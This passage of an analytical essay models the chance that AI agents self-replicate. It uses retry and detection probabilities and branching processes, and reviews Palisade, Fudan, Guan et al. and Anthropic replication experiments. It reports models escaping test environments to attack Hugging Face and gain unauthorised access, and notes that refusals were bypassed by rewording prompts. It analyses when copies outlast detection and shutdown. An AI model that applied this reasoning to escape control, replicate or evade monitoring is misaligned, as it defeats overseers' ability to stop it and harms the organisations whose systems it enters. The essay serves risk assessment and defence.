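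| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Agent keeps its progress | Agent starts again |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 19% | 12% |
| 20% | 47% | 26% |
| 10% | 67% | 41% |
| 1% | 96% | 87% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

When h is 1, s equals p, so the multiplied estimate applies when every failure is final. When h is 0, the agent is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of success rises quickly as h falls from 1 to 0, and an agent that keeps its progress replicates in almost half its campaigns even if one failure in five is final. The 6.5% figure is defensible as an estimate for a campaign only if nearly all failures are final.

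The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of eventually passing a step are the odds of passing it in one attempt, divided by h. At the machine step, the odds in one attempt are 3 to 7, so with h = 0.2 the odds of eventually passing are 15 to 7. Halving h doubles the odds of eventually passing each step.

The model by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues includes no such probability, but it allows a campaign to stop at any time. Its upper limits on campaign risk therefore still hold when some failures are final, although they may be much too high.

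In reality h differs between steps, and raising it reduces the chance of replication most at the steps where the agent fails most often. If h is 5% at every step, an agent that keeps its progress has an 81% chance of replicating. Raising h to 50% at the machine step alone lowers that chance to 42%. Raising h to 50% at the money step alone lowers the chance only to 77%, because the agent seldom fails there.

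Using an average value of h can also give the wrong result. Suppose half of all campaigns take place where nobody is watching, so that h is 0, and in the other half h is 40%. The average h is 20%, for which the table gives a 47% chance of success. The actual chance is 63%, because the unwatched campaigns all succeed and the others succeed 25% of the time.

### Money and accounts

An attempt that fails after the agent has rented a machine still costs the rent. But the point at which money runs out is more predictable than the point at which bad luck ends the campaign. If the agent can afford exactly four failures and the fifth ends the campaign, it completes the five steps 61% of the time. If each failure instead has a 20% chance of ending the campaign (h = 0.2), the fatal failure is still the fifth on average, but the agent completes the steps only 47% of the time, because some campaigns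 end at the first failure.

An agent that uses other people's machines may have no such bill. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm ran on stolen computing power, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing. It also ran its own copy of an open-weight model, so no AI company could cut it off. An agent that reaches its model through a commercial provider loses the model when the provider closes the account. According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic's researchers also considered this kind of replicator, which would use stolen credentials to run on commercial AI services. Closing accounts could therefore make h high for one kind of agent without changing it for another. There seems to be no public figure for how often a failed attempt leads a provider to close an account.

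### Warnings between organisations

A refusal can trigger a warning that makes all the remaining providers refuse too. With three independent providers, the agent has a 66% chance of getting a machine. If each refusal has a 50% chance of triggering such a warning, the agent's chance falls to 44%.

AI companies have begun to warn other organisations about what their models have done, but so far mostly after the event. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later counted four such incidents and said it had notified everyone affected. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it has notified dozens of third parties about harmful activity by its models. Such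 notices can help an organisation fix a vulnerability before the next campaign, but a warning raises h only if it reaches other providers while the agent is still applying to them.

### Detection and shutdown

The best-documented case of detection involves a break-in rather than an attempt at replication. In July 2026, an OpenAI system left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, an article on the Greek site Newsbeast, reports that the agents tried thousands of methods, repeated work they had already finished and hid their tracks poorly. Hugging Face still took three days to notice them. Its specialists then needed many hours to remove them, and staff rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

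If a thousand of the agents' actions failed before anyone noticed, the risk of being noticed was around one in a thousand per failed action. But h can be much higher, because one failed attempt at a step can contain many failed actions. If it contains 200, the chance that the attempt ends the campaign is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. An evaluator who estimates h from such an incident therefore has to use the same unit as for p.

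Anthropic's incidents suggest that detection can come even later, since the company discovered them while reviewing records of its tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A developer can search this way because it keeps records of what its models do, but it would have no such records of a copy running on someone else's machine.

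Other evidence suggests that h is higher where defenders are watching. Guan and colleagues' network had no active defences, so a failure did little more than delay the worm. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a commentary on that experiment, argues that modern security controls could have detected the worm's failed attempts. In Air and colleagues' tests, runs that failed late typically did so because a transfer timed out or the model ran out of room in its input. Such failures only end the run in a laboratory, but on a company's network an interrupted transfer might alert the staff.

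Detection also matters mainly because of what the defender can do next. Engineers have so far contained runaway agents by switching off the models, according to the Albanian news site Albeu, which summarises a TechCrunch report. While an agent runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can end the campaign as soon as it notices a failure. The developer can no longer do this once a copy runs elsewhere, so h may be lower for later copies than for the first.

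### When success gives the agent away

The formula for s includes only the danger from failures, but a successful step can attract attention too. Futurism quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who expects the models' size to expose them, because sending 100 gigabytes to every new machine is conspicuous.

If every attempt ends the campaign with probability h, whether it succeeds or fails, the agent has to pass each step and also escape notice while doing so. The chance for each step becomes

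p(1 − h) / (p + h − ph).

With h = 0.2, the five-step total falls from 47% to 15%. With h = 0.3, it falls to 5.7%, below the multiplied estimate of 6.5%. That estimate is therefore not a minimum if evaluators measured the step rates where nobody was trying to catch the agent. A defender who expects close monitoring can accept that agents retry and still argue that the estimate is too high.

### Whether defenders learn faster than the agent

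So far p and h have stayed the same throughout the campaign. If defenders learn from each failure, p falls or h rises. Suppose failures are harmless but every refusal halves the agent's chance with the next provider, from 30% to 15%, then 7.5%, and so on. Even with unlimited providers, the agent's chance of ever getting a machine is only 49%. If the chance falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of its first value and so on, the agent is certain to succeed eventually. Eventual success is certain unless the chances of all the future attempts add up to a finite number.

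Agents don't always learn much from a failure. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested this on visual puzzles that agents had failed and then restarted from the same position. In one set of 54 retries, the same failure recurred in 12 of the 18 that started with no record of it, 16 of the 18 that kept the agent's history, and 15 of the 18 that received a structured account of what had gone wrong and what to try next. The samples are too small to show that the records did harm, but most retries with either kind of record still failed in the same way. On a task closer to replication, Anthropic had a small model set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, with each new instance inheriting notes on its predecessor's strategies and failures, according to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill.

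After Hugging Face noticed the attack, its engineers used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed what had happened in hours instead of days, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформа Hugging Face зазнала кібератаки, повністю керованої автономними AI-агентами*. The company then closed the hole and rebuilt the damaged machines. Closing a hole blocks that route for every later copy of the agent, while what one copy learns helps the others only if it passes the information on.

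But Guan and colleagues argue that repairing one weakness blocks only one path, because their worm works out a new plan for each target. The worm could also use security advisories published after its model was trained, so defenders' warnings can help it attack. Lessons from one incident don't reliably prevent the next, either. According to thezvi, another OpenAI model escaped its test environment two months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused the model, and thezvi credits the company with responding much faster than before.

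The evidence suggests that defenders learn slowly during a campaign and faster between campaigns. At Hugging Face the agents had three days before anyone reacted, enough time for many retries. An agent that needs months of attempts gives defenders time to detect it, repair the weakness and warn others. High step success rates therefore make each attempt more likely to work and also let the agent finish before defenders have learned much.

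### When one copy becomes many

A running copy can try to make more copies, but defenders may remove it before it succeeds. If each copy makes n full attempts before defenders remove it, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, it leaves nq successors on average. If nq is above 1, each generation tends to be larger than the last.

Mathematicians call this a branching process. Each individual independently leaves a random number of successors, with the same probabilities for every individual. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, use the simplest version, the Galton–Watson process, to describe the early spread of computer worms. They apply the standard theorem that the line is certain to die out if the average number of successors is at most 1, and otherwise has some chance of growing without end.

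To find that chance, let d be the probability that the line starting from one copy dies out. For this to happen, each of the copy's n attempts must either fail, with probability 1 − q, or produce a copy whose own line dies out, with probability qd. So

d = (1 − q + qd)ⁿ.

The value d = 1 always solves this equation, but if nq is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one. Working through the generations shows why. With q = 6.5% and n = 20, the first copy has a 26% chance of leaving no successors. Putting 0.26 in place of d on the right-hand side gives 38%, the chance that the line has ended by the second generation. Repeating this gives 44%, then 48%, and the results approach the smaller solution, 56%, without passing it. That leaves a 44% chance of lasting growth.

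| Full attempts per copy | Average successors | Average total copies, including the first | Chance of lasting growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.97 | 36 | 0% |
| 16 | 1.04 | No limit | 7% |
| 20 | 1.30 | No limit | 44% |
| 30 | 1.94 | No limit | 80% |

When nq is below 1, the average total number of copies is 1/(1 − nq). With three attempts per copy, replication is rare and almost never repeats. With 15, the line still dies out, but after 36 copies on average. With 16, lasting growth becomes possible. Starting with more copies makes it more likely. Five copies with 20 attempts each have a 94% chance of starting lasting growth, since all five lines would have to die out to prevent it.

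Even when each copy produces more than one successor on average, growth can be slow. At 1.3 successors per copy, the number of copies doubles in just under three generations, and a single copy multiplying at that average rate needs about 53 generations to reach a million. This takes less than two months if a generation lasts a day, and about a year if it lasts a week. Anthropic expects that a replicator on household devices might be slow, "with a doubling time of days", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. By contrast, Code Red, a conventional worm, infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in 2001, as Sellke and colleagues recount.

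### Stopping growth without finding every copy

Defenders can stop growth without preventing every copy if they keep the average number of successors per copy below 1. Sellke and colleagues calculated what this would take for Code Red, a worm that tried internet addresses at random. About 360,000 vulnerable machines were spread over 4.3 billion addresses, so an infected machine had to try an average of about 11,930 addresses to find one victim. If no machine could contact more than 10,000 different addresses before a thorough check, the worm would die out. Starting from ten infected machines, the total number infected would stay below 360 with 99% probability.

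Such a limit would barely affect ordinary users. In 30 days of records from 1,645 computers at one laboratory, 97% had contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest had contacted about 4,000. The limit also works without anyone knowing which machines are infected. But it works so well against Code Red because the worm needed thousands of tries per victim. In the five-step example, an agent needs only about 15 attempts per new copy, so a limit in the thousands wouldn't restrain it.

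A limit on a worm's speed delays its spread but doesn't by itself end it. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) proposes slowing down machines that make many failed connections. In its model, a worm that scans half as fast takes twice as long to reach a given share of machines, which gives administrators time to act. For Sellke and colleagues, whether the worm dies out depends on the total number of tries each machine makes, however slowly.

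Speed does decide the outcome if defenders remove copies on a schedule. One test scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* has an automated process that periodically shuts down services to reclaim resources. If such a process removed every copy after ten days, a copy that needed half a day per attempt would make 20 attempts and its descendants could grow in number, while one that needed a full day would make ten and its descendants would die out. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's study describes a related trade-off between spreading fast and staying unnoticed, which Anthropic sees as an advantage for defenders.

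If failures are what get a copy removed, the condition for growth follows from h. Let S be the chance that a copy completes a campaign before a failure ends it, as in the table at the start of this section. The copy starts another campaign after each success, so it makes S/(1 − S) new copies on average. The number of copies tends to grow if this average is above 1, which happens when S is above one half. In the five-step example, S is above one half when h is below about 18% if the copy keeps its progress after a failure, or below about 7% if every failure sends it back to the first step. At h = 20%, an agent that keeps its progress has a 47% chance of making a first copy, but its line of copies is certain to die out eventually.

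### Limits of the branching model

The number of real targets is limited. If attempts on machines that already hold a copy are wasted, an average of 1.3 successors falls to 1 once 23% of suitable machines hold one. Sellke and colleagues therefore use the model only for the early phase, when infected machines are a tiny share of the vulnerable ones. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the worm spread more slowly as it approached the limit of 33 machines and only the harder targets remained.

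Copies are also unequal. One may run on a fast machine that nobody checks, while another disappears within an hour. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) shows that a worm's family tree can range from a single chain, in which each machine infects one other, to a tree in which some machines infect many. Growth is possible only if the average number of successors per copy is high enough, and its likelihood also depends on how much copies vary around that average. With an average of 1.3 successors, the chance of lasting growth is 44% if every copy makes exactly 20 attempts. It falls to 23% if copies can be removed after any failed attempt but still make 20 attempts on average, and to 4% if nine copies in ten disappear before their first attempt and the tenth makes 200.

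A successor may be less capable than the original, for instance because it runs a smaller model. AISI has a task called "Recursive Replication", which tests whether a copy can deploy further copies. AISI found that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to keep access to it, so their copies might not last long enough to make the attempts they need.

A common cause can make lasting growth possible even when the average number of successors per copy is below 1. Suppose q is 13% if a certain weakness is widespread and 0 if it isn't, and each is equally likely. With ten attempts per copy, the average is 0.65 successors, for which the table above gives no chance of lasting growth. But if the weakness is widespread, each copy leaves an average of 1.3 successors, so the overall chance of lasting growth is about 23%.

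Finally, the model assumes that defenders don't learn. If their repairs cut the average number of successors per copy by a tenth in each generation, that average falls from 1.3 to 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.95. Starting from one copy, the average size of a generation peaks at about 1.6 in the third and then shrinks towards zero. For the number of copies to keep growing, the agent would have to find new weaknesses or shorten its attempts at least as fast as defenders improve.

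## What end-to-end replication tests show

Most of the success rates in the examples so far were invented. Since December 2024, three research groups and Anthropic have had agents attempt all or most of the replication sequence on test machines. An end-to-end result doesn't depend on the assumptions behind multiplying step probabilities, but it holds only for the machines, tools and time limits of the test.

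### Breaking into a machine and installing a model

Air and colleagues, at the security lab Palisade Research, published the most detailed of these tests in May 2026. An agent on one machine received a single prompt to break into a second machine, copy a model and a harness onto it, and start the model there. The target had one flaw that was easy to exploit and kept its own login details where an intruder could find them. The prompt also specified which machine to attack.

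The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table is therefore how often it set up a working copy of Qwen, not of itself.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
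| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The samples are small, so the ranges are wide. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between about 65% and 90% for Opus 4.6 and between about 2% and 18% for Opus 4. The improvement over the nine months between the two releases is far too large to be chance. The newest commercial models tested date from February and March 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

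Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but accepting the task counts as another step when estimating what happens if someone gives the model the task once. GPT-5.4 accepted the task in 36 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of those 36, a success rate of 33% excluding refusals and 15% including them. This step is easy to retry, however, because refusals depended heavily on wording, and describing the task differently often avoided them. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third, which the researchers attributed to the third target's name in the prompt. Someone who releases an agent on purpose can reword the prompt until the model complies, so the rates that exclude refusals are the better guide to that threat.

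### Where the runs stopped

The table below shows results for five of the models at each of the eight milestones, counting only runs without a refusal. The Qwen models had an extra step, because the agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying.

| Runs that reached each point | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 | 36 | 47 |
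| Found the target application | 36 | 37 | 35 | 36 | 45 |
| Obtained login details | 36 | 37 | 35 | 36 | 34 |
| Logged in | 36 | 37 | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| Gained full control | 36 | 37 | 35 | 34 | 30 |
| Started a second agent | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| Found the model's files | 35 | 37 | 35 | 34 | 12 |
| Put the weights on the target | 8 | 32 | 35 | 29 | 9 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
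| The model answered | 2 | 6 | 29 | 12 | 9 |

Against these weak targets, the commercial models nearly always gained full control, and most of their failures came later. The hardest milestone changed from one Claude version to the next. Opus 4 seldom managed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually did, but the model it launched responded in only 6 of 26 cases. Opus 4.6 succeeded at each milestone at least 85% of the time. An argument that treated weight transfer as the weakest link, based on Opus 4's results, would have been out of date within six months.

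Of the 30 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B gained full control, 15 failed because a second agent never started. Replication doesn't require a second agent, but the researchers had divided the work between two so that neither would run out of room in its context window. If the second agent had always started, and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate, the model would have succeeded in 38% of runs instead of 19%.

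These counts look like material for checking the multiplied estimate, but they can't be used that way. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the milestones that every remaining run passed, the rates multiply to

35/36 × 34/35 × 29/34 = 29/36.

If the step success rates all come from the same runs, their product always equals the observed overall success rate, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. This holds even if agents skipped steps or one cause made them fail at several. Testing whether multiplying works requires measuring step rates in separate tests, each started from a prepared state, and comparing their product with the success rate of whole runs. Højmark and colleagues made that comparison for general tasks, but there seems to be no published equivalent for replication.

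### A success rate of 119%

The counts do show when agents left the expected path. In the skipped-login example mentioned near the start, Qwen3.5-122B made 114 runs against a second machine. It logged in on 90 of them and gained full control on 107. Dividing 107 by 90 gives a "success rate" of 119% for the step from login to full control, so at least 17 runs must have bypassed the login.

In this case the bypass made little difference to the total. Suppose an evaluator had measured each step separately and assumed that every agent must log in. Even with a perfect rate for gaining full control after login, the estimate would have been

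90/114 × 1 × 10/107 = 7.4%,

where 10/107 is the share of runs with full control that went on to produce a working copy. The actual rate was 10/114, or 8.8%. The estimate is too low by about a sixth, because login was already an easy step and a way round it couldn't add much.

GPT-5.1 produced a smaller anomaly of 101%, because the agent found the model's files in 78 runs but gained full control of the target in only 77. The files were on the agent's own machine, so it could look for them before breaking in. The agent took two steps in a different order from the table, without skipping any.

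Opus 4.6 downloaded the weights from a public website, instead of copying them from its own machine, more often than any other model tested. This works only for open-weight models, so an agent trying to copy Claude couldn't have done it.

### Three machines in a row

After a successful run, Air and colleagues saved the state of the target machine exactly as the agent had left it. They then started new runs from the saved copy, which attacked the next machine. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs against the first machine, 10 of 114 against the second and 6 of 94 against the third. Multiplied together, this gives

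9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 = 0.00107,

or about one in 930. If refusals count as failures, it is about one in 11,000.

The first figure estimates the chance that an agent produces a chain of three copies when each agent in the chain gets a single run. It is rough, because it rests on 25 successes and its typical error is more than half its value. It also includes the failures to start a second agent. Without those failures, and with the other rates unchanged, it would be about one in 80.

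The researchers never had to repeat a success, so they didn't need 930 campaigns to reach a third copy. At these rates, getting through all three machines takes an average of about 32 runs if the evaluator saves each success, and about 1,130 if the evaluator goes back to the first machine after every failure.

A real copy would have much the same effect as saving the machine's state in the laboratory, because a copy that fails to take over the next machine is normally still running and can try again until somebody removes it. If each copy can make up to twenty independent attempts on the next machine, the chance of completing the chain is 61%. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so twenty attempts would take less than a day per machine. The figure of one in 930 is correct for copies that get one try each, but it is far too low for copies that persist.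 At the second machine's success rate, the number of copies would grow only if each made at least twelve attempts before being removed.

In most of these runs, the researchers' program launched the agent on the saved copy. When the first agents had to arrange the next launch themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B went further, replicating three times in a row. Air and colleagues gave it one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and no human intervened. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working.

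This proves that a chain can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers write that they launched the model "once" but don't state whether earlier launches had failed. Against the first laboratory target, the same model succeeded in a third of its runs. If that rate applied to all three machines, a chain would succeed one time in 27. Even if the successful launch was the only one, one success in one try rules out only rates below 2.5%, at 97.5% confidence.

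### The simulator's 13,000 copies

Palisade also published a simulator that lets users set the success rate, number of targets, network speed and duration. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it gives 13,000 copies after twelve hours for Claude Opus, assuming unlimited targets. The researchers call this an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. If every copy makes one attempt each 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 per round. Twelve hours contain sixteen rounds, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300. This assumes that no copies are removed and that each new copy is as skilled as the first. But the copies Opus made in the experiment ran Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19% of its runs against the first machine. At that rate, sixteen rounds give only about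 16 copies. The larger figure applies to a model that has Opus's skill and can also copy its own weights, and no run tested such a model.

### Fudan University's tests with access provided

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could copy themselves to a device they had permission to use, without needing to break in (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They built 32 agents from open-weight models and gave each ten trials. The agent had to log in to the device, transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial succeeded if the copied model and harness both answered requests and the copy didn't depend on the original. Eleven agents succeeded at least once. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters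 to 70% for one with 123 billion.

Ten failures don't prove that the other 21 agents were incapable, but it is unlikely that many of them had success rates above 30%.

Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which tested their models on separate tasks related to replication and concluded that the risk was minimal. The models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below GPT-o1 and Gemini 1.0 on many public leaderboards. The difference in tasks, rather than the error that critics expect from testing steps separately, could explain this contrast. An agent that already has access to a machine can copy itself even if it fails at acquiring resources. Pan and colleagues also used their own harness, which prompted the model to plan three steps ahead, and the companies had published too little about theirs for a comparison.

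An earlier Fudan test, from December 2024, drew a similar objection. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the system copied its weights and harness to another file system and adapted to errors. But it points out that this falls short of METR's broader threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation.

Access can't explain all of the difference between the Fudan and Palisade results. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of its target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, a much lower rate than the best Fudan agents reached with older models. The tests differed in the size of the model to be copied, the harness and the machines, and no experiment has separated their effects. Multiplying the break-in rate from one test by the "install the model" rate from the other could therefore give a result that is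 wrong by a factor of ten.

### A worm with a week to try again

Only one of these experiments gave copies days to retry. Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions reported it in June 2026. They released their worm fifteen times into the network of 33 weak machines. After a week, it had started copies on an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

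Retries helped the worm much more on some machines than on others. It took over one machine on all 15 attempts. On another, only nine of 44 attempts succeeded, but because the worm kept trying, it took over the machine in nine of 15 runs, or 60%. Six of the machines accounted for nearly a third of all attempts, but only 19 of those 310 attempts succeeded. Some failed attempts also seem to have left the target's software unresponsive, which could make later attempts harder.

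Successes on different machines were also connected, because several machines could be entered only with passwords that the worm had found elsewhere, and the copies shared what they found. In one further run, excluded from the results, the researchers had accidentally packed the administrators' passwords for the whole network with the worm's code. The worm found them and spread rapidly, since those passwords made success likely on nearly every machine at once. The researchers then stopped every agent except one they had overlooked, and that agent started a second wave.

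The main experiment doesn't meet a strict definition of replication, because each new copy consisted of the harness without the weights. To save processors, the researchers let all the copies use models on a shared pool of machines. They tested model installation separately on the network's five machines designated for graphics processors, giving the agent full control at the start. The agent launched a copy in 30 of 32 attempts, and in 22 of those the copy used a working model the agent had installed. An agent that failed to install the model could fall back on the shared pool.

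Estimating the chance of a fully independent copy therefore still requires multiplication. In the main experiment, 56 of 108 attempts on those five machines gained full control. Multiplying that rate by 22/32 gives 36% per attempt. The estimate assumes that a machine the worm has just broken into is as easy to work on as one the researchers prepared, which nobody has tested. The 22 successes also depended partly on ready-made functions for packing and launching the agent's code, which Guan and colleagues supplied because the agent kept making errors when it wrote these commands itself.

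### Anthropic's statement of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic described experiments with smaller models on cheap household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the many steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* describes an experiment in which a Google model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, and the models replicated over a simplified network.

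A model that can complete the individual steps but seldom the whole sequence fits well with the case for multiplying step probabilities, though early mistakes that spoil later steps would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations would require success rates for both the steps and the sequence.

Anthropic also said in the statement that a more realistic worst case might be a swarm of different models on different hardware, using "a variety of replication schemes". This supports the critics, because such a swarm would have many routes to replication, and a weakness in one model wouldn't stop the others.

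Anthropic also predicted that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The Palisade results show how quickly overall success can rise when a task has many steps. Over eight milestones, an overall success rate of 6% corresponds to an average of about 70% per milestone, and 81% corresponds to about 97%, so a moderate improvement at each step is enough to turn rare success into the usual result. But the prediction is an extrapolation, and RTTNews' *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the experiments didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. According to The Indian Express, some outside experts replied that models are too big to move efficiently, and some accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration".

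### Objections to the tests, and the replies

None of the published tests covers every part of replication.

| Test | Getting the machine | Installing the model | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers provided access | Yes | Trial ended |
| Air and colleagues, first machine | Agent broke into a named, weak machine | Yes | Run ended |
| Air and colleagues, chain on rented machines | Same, three times | Yes | Copies attacked the next machine |
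| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Worm found and broke into weak machines | No, copies used a shared model | Copies attacked others for up to a week |
| Guan and colleagues, separate test | Researchers provided full control | Yes | Test ended |

The most common objection to the Palisade study, raised in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, is that its targets had planted flaws. Air and colleagues concede that the targets lacked the defences of real systems and that real applications rarely expose login details this way. They reply that AI models' break-in skills are improving independently, and that their main contribution concerns the copying that follows a break-in. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but 81% still can't be taken as the chance of success against a real company. Once Opus 4.6 had full control, it produced a working copy in 29 of 35 runs. If it could gain control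 of a defended machine only 5% of the time, its overall success rate would be about 4%.

Naming the target also removed the step of finding a machine that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Air and colleagues didn't test this step, which they think is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They respond that capable models are getting smaller and suitable processors more common. A high-end consumer graphics card can run a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, for example. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. Neither point shows how many of these machines an agent could reach and break into. Until somebody measures that, estimating the real-world chance means multiplying the laboratory result by an unknown factor.

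Air and colleagues respond to the objection that the size of the files would expose the agent. They say that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, that their agents used several different methods, and that a replication takes under an hour, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The comparison of times is weaker than it sounds because the median covers all kinds of intrusions, including quiet ones that move very little data. The first reply is stronger because machines that can run a large model often receive large models anyway.

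Palisade's researchers expect today's barriers to fall as AI agents improve, although The Decoder adds that defences are improving too and that the future balance between attack and defence is an open question. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about AI getting out of control on its own than about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. Criminals could also choose the targets and back up every working copy, so a failed chain would restart from its last success, as it did in Palisade's laboratory.
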